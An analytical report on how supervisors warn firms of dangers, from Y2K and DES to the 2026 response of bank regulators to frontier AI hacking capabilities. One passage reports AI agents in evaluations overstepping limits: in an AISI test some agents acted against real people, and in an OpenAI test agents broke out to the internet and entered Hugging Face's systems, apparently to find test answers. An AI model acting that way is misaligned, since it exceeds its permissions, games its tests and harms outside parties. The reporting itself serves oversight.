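Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have read "00" as 1900. A bank's systems could then have miscalculated interest or stopped working. Programmers had understood this problem for years, and American bank supervisors had no special knowledge of it. But the supervisors could compare thousands of banks and set them all the same deadlines.

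The supervisors worked through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the American banking agencies. Its examination procedures date from May 1997. A later checklist for examiners divided each bank's project into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. Guidance papers set banks deadlines for tasks such as testing systems, making contingency plans and finding out whether customers were ready. Examiners visited the banks and rated each one "satisfactory", "needs improvement" or "unsatisfactory". The FDIC explained that a missed deadline did not settle the rating, because examiners also considered whether the bank had enough money and competent managers for the job.

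The agencies followed up on individual banks. The OCC kept a datasheet on each national bank, pressed those that fell behind and used the sheets to decide whether to take enforcement action. If a bank missed a milestone but still had a satisfactory rating, someone had to write an exception report, which made it harder for a lenient examiner to overlook the delay.

Banks' Y2K ratings improved quickly. The FDIC (1998) announced that its examiners had visited all 6,034 institutions it supervised and found 5,296, about 88%, making satisfactory progress. By 16 September 1999, 99.7% of all insured institutions had a satisfactory rating, according to the OCC's *Federal Regulators Report to Nation on Y2K Progress* (1999). The two figures cover different groups of banks, but the improvement is clear. American banks then went through the date change without serious trouble.

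People still argue about whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. American banks spent more than $8 billion on them. Sceptics point out that some countries, including Italy, started late and spent much less, yet also had few serious failures when the date changed. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old computers and ran much of the same software, which its makers had already corrected. The late starters could also copy what others had learned.

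The FFIEC took the quiet New Year as proof that banks and their supervisors had been well prepared, but it would also have been quiet if there had been little to repair. A better test would compare banks that did the work with similar banks that did not, but the supervisors' success made this nearly impossible. By the autumn of 1999, only about three institutions in a thousand lacked a satisfactory rating. Some of the work was clearly needed, since bank engineers found and corrected date errors in their programs, but it is unknown whether the last billion dollars spent made banks much safer.

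The case is good evidence for the narrower claim that supervisors can get thousands of firms to do tedious and expensive technical work by a fixed date if the task is clear, the firms accept the reason for it and examiners check each firm. The FFIEC (2000) urged banks that March to apply the lessons to other technology projects. Few other dangers, however, have a date that everyone knows years ahead and that no attacker can bring forward.

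### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and its central computer. The cipher IBM developed became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, advised IBM on the cipher. IBM and the government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design.

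The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew by 1974 of a powerful method of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed the method and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith, a member of the team, disclosed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

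The attack works on pairs of messages. DES mixes a secret key into a message with an operation called XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the same key bits go into two messages, they cancel out when the attacker compares the results:

(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

The difference between the two messages at that point is therefore the same whatever the key is. DES then passes the message through small lookup tables called S-boxes, and repeats the process for 16 rounds. If a certain difference going into a table usually produces one particular difference coming out, an attacker can predict how the difference will change from round to round. When a pair of encrypted messages matches the prediction, the attacker can start to deduce the key.

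IBM's team chose tables that made such predictions unreliable. For any difference going in, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the designers required that no more than eight of them give the same difference coming out. Each prediction about a table is therefore right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced any usable pattern through many tables, at least 1.6 per round on average. Over 12 rounds that makes about 19 tables, so the chance that every prediction holds is at most (1/4)^19, or about one in 275 billion. (This treats the tables as independent, which is only approximately true.)

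Outsiders knew none of this. They saw unexplained tables in a cipher that a spy agency had helped to shape, and many suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. The suspicion was reasonable. An encyclopedia article on DES in the digital library SolarSPELL quotes an account in which the NSA helped strengthen the tables but also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so DES had 256 times fewer keys than originally planned. The NSA had strengthened the cipher against a secret attack while weakening it against the obvious attack of trying every key, and a bank could not tell which changes made the cipher safer.

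Independent evidence helped settle the question of the tables. Biham and Shamir found the attack on their own and published it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. Their method broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer and was faster than trying every key on versions with up to 15 rounds, but the real cipher has 16. Their later attack on the full version required getting the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. Coppersmith is hardly neutral, and says he has strong opinions about DES. But anybody can check the published tables against the rules he listed, and other researchers had already worked out several of those rules from the tables alone.

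DES protected the banks that used it from an attack they had never heard of, without their having to believe a warning. Designers of other ciphers had no such help. In the late 1980s, cryptographers used closely related ideas to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telecoms company NTT. IBM and the NSA had known of the danger for over a decade. Their silence preserved an American advantage in codebreaking, but it left anyone relying on a weaker cipher unknowingly exposed.

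### What went wrong at each step, and what five cases cannot show

Before the Three Mile Island accident, individuals noticed the danger, but their warnings did not reach the plants. The FAA noticed the danger from the 737 MAX but told airlines only part of what it knew and acted too slowly. Before September 2001, the FAA's circulars reached the airlines, but neither the FAA nor the airlines believed in the threat of a domestic attack strongly enough to act. The year 2000 effort completed all four steps of noticing, telling, believing and acting, though it remains unclear how much of the danger was real. With DES, IBM and the NSA noticed the danger and acted without telling anyone, and for years afterwards many people did not believe that the cipher was sound.

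More warnings would have helped most at Three Mile Island, where clear instructions might have prevented the accident. They would probably have done less in 2001, because airlines already had circulars, and an overseer that doubts its own warning is unlikely to persuade others to spend money acting on it. The choice between ordering and advising firms to address such a danger is partly a question of detailed rules versus broad principles.

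These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often overseers are right. Suppose overseers issue 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are correct. Firms heed 40 of the 50 and avoid disaster. They ignore the other ten, and each time a disaster follows and an inquiry finds the warning. Someone who read only the ten inquiries would conclude that overseers had been right every time, although only 5% of their warnings were correct.

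Investigators also work backwards from a known failure. At Three Mile Island, they knew which valve had stuck before they looked for memos about it, whereas an NRC official in 1978 had that memo among many others about things that never went wrong. The 105 FAA summaries are closer to a full count of warnings, since they include at least some that nobody would otherwise remember.

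## Banks and their supervisors after Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Nobody yet knows how the warnings that supervisors gave banks in 2026 will turn out, so hindsight cannot distort them as it does the story of Three Mile Island. They began after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. APRA named the model in its letter to firms that month. In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told British firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that could work as fast as an attack by AI. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, oversees how British financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.)

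Some overseers knew something about Mythos that most banks did not, but only briefly and only about what the model could do. Anthropic knew before any of them, and at least one large American bank had the model before most supervisors did.

### What the first tests showed

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic deployed it. The most demanding test it passed was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

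AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference between the two Mythos versions well, because two equally skilled versions, each succeeding 45% of the time, would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Some real improvement still seems likely, because the newer version also completed a second network, a simulated power plant, in three of ten attempts, and the first version had never completed it.

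These networks were easier targets than a bank's network. The model started with access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it was inside. A bank's head of security could accept every figure and still reasonably doubt that the result applied to the bank.

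In another test, described by Crisanto and colleagues, researchers gave each model evidence of a known weakness in real software and asked it to produce a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases, or 17%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 120, up from 54 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Even a 17% success rate is useful to an attacker, who can try many weaknesses and needs only one to work.

### How fast the models were improving

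A bank planning its defences also needs to know how quickly the danger is growing. AISI estimates this from the time a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that the best models can complete. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could handle autonomously was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over a year, task length would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. If a bank took 14 months to replace an old payments system, then at the 4.7-month rate the models available at the end of the project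 could handle tasks about eight times as long as those available at the start.

The doubling time is less certain than one decimal place suggests. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and most task lengths were experts' estimates rather than measured times. It also limited how much computing each model could use, because without the limit the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a length. But leaving out any single model before Mythos still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit research group that measures AI models on the wider field of software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Rapid growth is well supported, but AISI says its curve is not a forecast.

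Attackers also have to get hold of a capable model. Anthropic can refuse to give Mythos to criminals, but it cannot stop them from using an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the July gap also held for Mythos, a model with similar abilities would have become freely downloadable between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that open models might not match a jump as large as Mythos's on the same schedule.

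### The December result

AISI's next networks were harder. One, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. An American security company helped build it, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

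This answers part of the objection to the April tests, because Zero Energy had automated security software and much stronger controls. It still had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Zorz lists several other limits:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems.
- One standard Windows protection was also off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
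- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Luck cannot explain 12 successes out of 12, but the configuration error may explain some of them. A bank might be easier to attack than Zero Energy if its systems are old, or much harder if it has a good security team. The NCSC took the result seriously enough to respond the same day, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

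### Who had the models, and when

Anthropic could study Mythos before anyone else. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it reported that the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in some of the world's most important software. Anthropic also reported that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. It therefore knew where many of the weaknesses were, which no bank supervisor could have worked out from a test on a simulated network.

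The first outsiders to get the model were mostly companies. JPMorgan Chase was among the launch partners in April, along with Microsoft and Google, and more than 50 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The dates below come from Crisanto and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Selected partners, including JPMorgan Chase |
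| 23 April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
| 7 May | OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses less security work | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including the payments network Swift and the EU's cyber security agency |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public for Fable 5, with safeguards; selected defenders for Mythos 5 |
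| 12 June | The US government imposed an export control | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign users |
| 26 June | OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models | A small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government |
| 1 July | The US government lifted the control | Foreign users regained access |

JPMorgan had an eight-week lead over the European organisations that joined on 2 June, and the export control then cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models for 19 days. American officials worried that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Before lifting the control, they allowed about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5, one of the strongest models available. European banks and their supervisors still had access to neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5. The control did not cover GPT-5.5, which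 limited the practical loss.

The release of GPT-5.5 also weakens the idea that AISI had a long lead over banks. The model roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's puzzles, and OpenAI made it publicly available 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Any bank with capable security staff could then have tried it. The public version's safeguards would have got in the way of some of this work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders were seeing frontier models refuse their requests. Still, a bank that knew nothing about these abilities in June could no longer blame a lack of access.

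The developer was ahead again in August. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed its forthcoming model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. The delay came almost four months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. In a statement, OpenAI said it would work with governments and safety institutes and recommend security controls to the outside organisations running its riskier tests.

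AISI had reason to want such controls. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. The test, described in AISI's incident report, compared two simulated networks and involved seven models and 122 runs. The testers had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, and the agents misused it in a few runs. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI already knew a good deal about Astra, while AISI, the public body best placed to check, had suspended some of its tests.

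OpenAI was also surprised in July, when agents in one of its internal tests broke out onto the internet and entered the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Crisanto and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that abilities seen in controlled tests can carry over to real systems. They add that OpenAI had relaxed the normal safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power, so the incident is weaker evidence about the products the public can buy.

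### What supervisors found when they looked at firms

APRA's late-2025 review of selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees is the best evidence that a supervisor saw something firms had missed. APRA reported that many boards relied too much on vendors and were still developing the technical literacy they needed to question management about AI. Firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology". They had not adapted their login controls to AI agents, and their patching schedules did not consistently keep pace with current threats. Internal auditors often lacked the skills to examine AI.

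APRA chose these firms because they were large, and it did not publish how many had each weakness, so the review cannot show how common the problems are. The review also took place before Mythos, and much of it concerned the risks of using AI rather than the risk of being attacked with it. A board can also be unaware of something its own engineers know well. APRA presumably learned about slow patching from people at the firms. Where the engineers knew and the board did not, APRA helped by telling the board.

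According to the same letter, which APRA wrote in April, firms had already acknowledged to APRA that their cyber security needed a "step change". This is evidence that they did not have to be told.

APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which oversees companies and markets, then held nine roundtables in June and July. More than 600 people attended from over 380 organisations, including large banks, mortgage brokers and their technology suppliers. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that the participants' main message was the need to move from awareness to action. Boards had become more engaged, and for many the danger became clear through Anthropic's own post about Mythos rather than through a supervisor.

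The participants were more worried about what would happen during an attack. A bank might have to shut down a service within minutes, and its managers might not know who had the authority to decide. The participants wanted boards to settle such questions in advance. They also thought defensive AI was promising, but that few firms could yet use it at scale with good controls.

The claim of awareness may be a little overstated. The participants were speaking in front of their regulators, and a firm that had not understood the danger would have been reluctant to admit it there. The regulators wrote the summary, which does not give the number of participants who held each view. The industry associations that took part represent more than 70,000 members, and a small firm of financial advisers may know much less than the person who spoke for it. Some of the larger firms evidently saw this gap,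 since they arranged workshops for less advanced ones.

On 2 September, Britain's FCA published findings on how firms were using, testing and preparing for frontier models with hacking abilities. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) explains that the findings summarise what firms told the regulator and introduce no new rules or expectations. The FCA was mostly learning from firms. According to MLex's *Financial firms struggle to address AI-discovered cyber flaws, UK FCA says* (2026), the main finding was that AI was uncovering flaws faster than firms could deal with them, which increased the pressure on engineers. Several firms told the FCA that automated discovery helped little when their other processes could not keep up with the volume of results.

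The finding complicates the advice that British authorities had given in May. A bank that uses AI to search its own software may end up with a thousand newly found flaws and the same 20 engineers to fix them. It still benefits, because it can fix the worst flaws first. But a shortage of engineers' time now limits its safety more than a lack of knowledge about the flaws, and another warning about the power of frontier models will not give it more engineers. Managers can shift staff and money only if they know about the problem. The FCA thinks senior leaders and risk committees may need a clearer picture of how frontier AI affects the backlog, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

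The three exercises all indicate that by the summer many firms had heard of the danger and were finding it hard to act. They cannot establish that boards went from ignorant in late 2025 to aware by July and overwhelmed by September, because they covered different firms and used different questions, and one took place in another country.

### Supervisors' questions in October

By October, supervisors were asking for information at least as much as they were giving it. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, a Reuters article based on six anonymous sources, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported that three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in their cyber defences, and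 whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

The regulators asked about exposure and controls, which they would not have needed to do if they already had good answers. The standard theory of regulation predicts such questions.

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. Their officials worried that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had feared. A senior executive at a large European bank was just as worried, and told Reuters that major damage could come within six months. The executive and the officials may have been relying on the same public evidence, so their agreement does not make the six-month figure much more credible. But it is evidence against the view that supervisors were worried and banks were not.

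Other firms were warning about the risks on their own initiative. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, was urging other corporate leaders to join an American industry group on AI risks. But Crisanto and colleagues found that while some major institutions considered frontier AI a potential threat to the whole financial system, others thought their existing risk management could handle it.

### Who was ahead on each kind of knowledge

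Throughout the year, the developers knew the most about what the models could do. In early April, AISI and the companies with early access came next, and AISI knew more than nearly all banks until it published its results. From then on, a large bank could read the same figures as its supervisor, and after 23 April it could experiment with a similar model. JPMorgan was probably ahead of most financial supervisors from the start. The claim that supervisors knew more is most plausible for firms such as small lenders and mortgage brokers, which may well have learned of the danger from a regulator. AISI regained some of its lead in December, when it could offer an independent measurement of abilities that OpenAI had disclosed first.

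There is little sign that supervisors knew more than banks about how often people will use such a model to attack a bank. Developers can monitor misuse of their own products. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and Crisanto and colleagues report that the share of users it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Security companies can observe attacks directly. CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks.

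Such cases prove that attackers use AI, but not how often. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Perhaps the patches worked, attackers did not yet have good enough models, or the agencies expected too much too soon. Three months is too short to tell. The agencies may have had secret evidence about attackers' plans, in which case they knew more than the banks, but outsiders cannot check this.

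Banks were better placed than their supervisors all year to know their own exposure, although APRA's review shows that they had not fully used this advantage. A firm that does not know which AI model its software depends on cannot tell its supervisor. Banks with early access to Mythos could use it to close some of these gaps in their knowledge. Supervisors had a better chance of spotting suppliers that many banks share, but in October the American regulators were still asking individual banks fairly basic questions about what technology they used.

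The banks' lead was clearest on controls. The FCA learned from firms that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. The Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, argued to authorities that banks should patch faster, even outside their usual maintenance hours, and that this would require more tolerance for planned downtime. If a supervisor presses a bank to patch within days and then criticises it for taking its payment system offline to do so, the bank will probably patch more slowly.

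## Whom to warn, and how to be believed

An overseer that learns of a danger must first decide whom to tell, how much to say, and how to convince a sceptical firm. In 2026, overseers took very different approaches. American officials spoke in private to the heads of five large banks. British authorities published a statement for every financial firm they regulate, and the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the banks it supervises and gave them a deadline.

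### The argument for a duty to warn

The argument that an overseer ought to warn firms has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The overseer knows of a danger.
2. A firm could reduce the harm if the overseer told it.
3. Telling the firm would not cause greater harm than it prevents.
4. So the overseer should tell the firm.

The argument assumes that a public body should prevent serious harm when it can easily do so. Few people would dispute this about a body that supervises banks, but the argument's other premises are less secure.

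An overseer that waits until it is certain of a danger will usually warn too late. A more sensible standard is to warn when it has good evidence that the firm doesn't have, but the American officials who warned banks about Mythos may have only partly met it. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, and it had also briefed some people in industry, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Financial institutions had also warned the Treasury that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems, according to Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026).

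The second premise was also only partly true of Mythos. A bank cannot correct a flaw in an operating system that another company writes, and Sullivan & Cromwell, an American law firm, told clients that software users could not reasonably discover such flaws themselves. A bank can still limit the damage, and the law firm recommended faster patching, tighter control of who can log in to what, and better detection of intruders. It admitted that none of this was new, so the warning's main use was to get banks to spend money and staff time sooner on things they already knew how to do. For a small bank that rents nearly all its software, an overseer might do more good by warning the supplier.

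The third premise depends on what the overseer says. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Three of his types matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, because people who mean harm may not have realised how useful it is.

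A list of the unpatched flaws that Mythos had found would be a serious data hazard. Overseers could no longer keep secret the general idea that an AI model could find such flaws, because Anthropic published it on 7 April. A public warning from a finance minister would still be an attention hazard because it might lead more criminals to try the method, though criminals who follow security news would probably have noticed Anthropic's announcement anyway. A warning can also do harm without any attacker, if it makes depositors rush to withdraw their money.

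Bostrom's types help an overseer find the possible harms of sharing what it knows, but it still has to weigh them against the harm of silence. It can also share only part of what it knows. For example, it can advise every bank to expect many urgent patches without naming the flaws, and give the details only to the companies that can write the patches. The argument therefore supports a duty to give a general warning to every firm that could use it, but seldom a duty to share everything, especially since each additional recipient could leak the information.

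### The meeting of 7 April

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley at the Treasury in Washington. They had also invited Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, which already had access to the model, but he could not attend. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites unnamed people who said the officials arranged the meeting at short notice to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Many of the executives were already in town for an industry group's meeting.

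Two officials have confirmed the meeting on the record. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox News that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called this type of discussion "extremely beneficial" to protecting the banking system. Neither gave details of what Bessent and Powell said. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, writes in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an online commentary for the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the bankers heard anything beyond what Anthropic published the same day.

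The best defence of the meeting is its speed. Bessent and Powell reached five people who could redirect large security budgets that week. The British authorities published their joint statement 38 days after Anthropic's announcement. The ECB sent its formal letter after 91 days, though it had urged banks in late May to speed up their repairs. The choice of banks also has a reasonable explanation, since regulators classify all of them as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could damage the wider financial system.

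Secrecy is harder to defend. In private, officials can talk frankly about things they are unsure of without frightening depositors. Shah adds that agencies also avoid written records because opponents in a lawsuit can demand them and because they can set a kind of precedent that limits what the agency does later. But journalists reported the meeting within about two days, and the public learned, with no official explanation, that the Treasury Secretary had urgently summoned Wall Street's leaders. A short, dull notice on the afternoon of the meeting would probably have alarmed people less.

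### Smaller firms and the public

The five banks at the meeting have some of the largest security teams in the industry, so they probably needed the warning less than the small banks that were not there.

Bowman said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos. The ESRB, in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026), notes that much of the cost of defence is fixed, so it weighs more on small institutions, and that the weakest link in the chain may affect the stability of the whole system. The ESRB also objects to arrangements that give only some institutions or countries access to the models. It was writing about Europe's access to AI, but its point about weak links also applies to briefings.

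Small banks left out of the meeting could still read the facts about the model in Anthropic's announcement, but they lacked a supervisor's opinion of what those facts meant for a bank. In late May, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that American regulators had still set no formal expectations. In the meantime, firms had to rely on intermediaries. In a memorandum of 15 April, Sullivan & Cromwell pieced the private warning together from news reports and turned it into advice for companies in general, but a small bank without an expensive law firm may never have seen it.

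The public's loss is less clear. A depositor can do little about a flaw in a bank's software, and an early warning might have caused the panic that officials feared. But the public has an interest in judging its officials later. If an attack succeeds, Bessent and Powell may say their warning was clear and the banks may say it was vague, and nobody will be able to check without a record.

Shah's main concern is this lack of a record. He proposes that the American financial agencies and the government's cyber security agency jointly issue guidance with four parts:

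- **When to hold a meeting.** The agencies would name conditions in advance, such as a credible technical assessment that a model is much better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws, and evidence that it has done so in software that supervised firms use.
- **Who must attend.** The head of each systemically important bank would have to come in person, along with other institutions of similar importance and major energy and healthcare organisations.
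- **A written summary.** The agencies would send one to those who attended, within a fixed period and in confidence.
- **What attendees do next.** Each would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response and include the findings in its regular risk assessment.

The written summary is the most useful of these and would take little effort. Engineers who were not in the room could read the warning and rely less on their chief executive's memory. But the proposal would do little for the firms left out in April. Shah would add energy and healthcare companies but not small banks, and he asks for no public disclosure. The agencies could also easily send every supervised bank a version of the summary without the sensitive details. Shah says the framework would not change any institution's obligations, yet its fourth part gives attendees three new tasks. The American agencies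 accept that their guidance does not bind banks, so without a formal rule they could probably only request these tasks.

### Why a firm may doubt a true warning

A week after the meeting, opinion was divided. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, told analysts that the bank was "hyper-aware" of the new model's abilities and was accelerating its investment in security. But American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* also quotes Alex Stamos, a security expert at an AI start-up, who dismissed Anthropic's framing as a "marketing schtick". The security company Aisle tested small, cheap, freely downloadable models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased and found that they reproduced much of the same analysis.

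Aisle's result is a weaker reason for doubt than it looks. Analysing a flaw that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. And if cheap models could do the same work, banks had more to fear, since attackers already had those models. Stamos's suspicion is more important for overseers, because people who doubt a developer's motives will also doubt officials who repeat its claims, unless the officials have checked the claims themselves or can point to a body that has, such as the AI Security Institute.

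Overseers have their own motives. A bank supervisor, for example, does not pay for the bank's security, so it tends to want more caution than the bank does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models how this kind of difference affects a warning. One side knows something, the other decides what to do, and the two want somewhat different things. Economists call such communication "cheap talk" because the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the listener cannot check it.

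Suppose an overseer learns how serious a danger is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a bank thinks every score equally likely. If the bank knew the score, it would want to spend that many millions of pounds on security, so £40 million for a score of 40. The overseer always wants it to spend £10 million more. If the bank believed whatever score it heard, the overseer would report 50 when the truth was 40. The bank, knowing this, would subtract 10, which would give the overseer a reason to add more, and soon the bank could learn nothing from an exact score.

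Crawford and Sobel showed that a vaguer message can still be believed. Suppose the overseer says only "low" when the score is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The bank then spends the average for that range, which is £15 million after "low" and £65 million after "high". The overseer now has no reason to lie. At a score of 20, it wants the bank to spend £30 million, which is closer to £15 million than to £65 million. At exactly 30, it wants £40 million, which is equally far from both.

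| True score | What the overseer says | What the bank spends | What the bank would spend if it knew the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | "Low" | £15 million | £20 million |
| 35 | "High" | £65 million | £35 million |
| 95 | "High" | £65 million | £95 million |

In the last row, the overseer truthfully warns of a grave danger, but the bank responds too weakly, even by its own standards, because "high" also covers much milder cases. With these numbers, the bank can believe at most two levels of warning. If the overseer wanted the bank to spend an extra £25 million or more, no message would be credible.

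The less its assumptions hold, the less the model applies to real warnings. A bank can check some of the evidence itself. From late April, for instance, its staff could experiment with GPT-5.5. The sender can also back up a warning with a sacrifice. When the ECB wrote to banks in July, it postponed its annual questionnaire on their IT risks by five months so that they could concentrate on the threat. A supervisor that gives up information it normally insists on is probably worried, although this was a small sacrifice. Anthropic made a much larger one by holding back a product it could have sold, but Stamos was still unconvinced, perhaps because the decision also brought Anthropic a lot of publicity.

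### False alarms

An honest overseer can also lose its audience by warning of things that do not happen. Most of the good evidence for this comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and everyone can see which came true.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different proportions of false tornado warnings. They adjusted statistically for other influences on casualties. Where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly, a typical difference between areas), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. This is a large effect, but false alarms were not randomly assigned to areas, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of it.

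JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found much less harm from false alarms in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, where, as in the rest of the country, most tornado warnings are false alarms. The actual proportion of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, which may be why the false alarms did so little harm. However, survey answers are weaker evidence than records of deaths and injuries.

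In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide night after night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if unsalted roads froze. Participants whose computerised advice gave more false alarms trusted it less and followed it less often. Making false alarms slightly rarer hardly helped, but participants who were also told the probability of frost followed the advice more and made better decisions.

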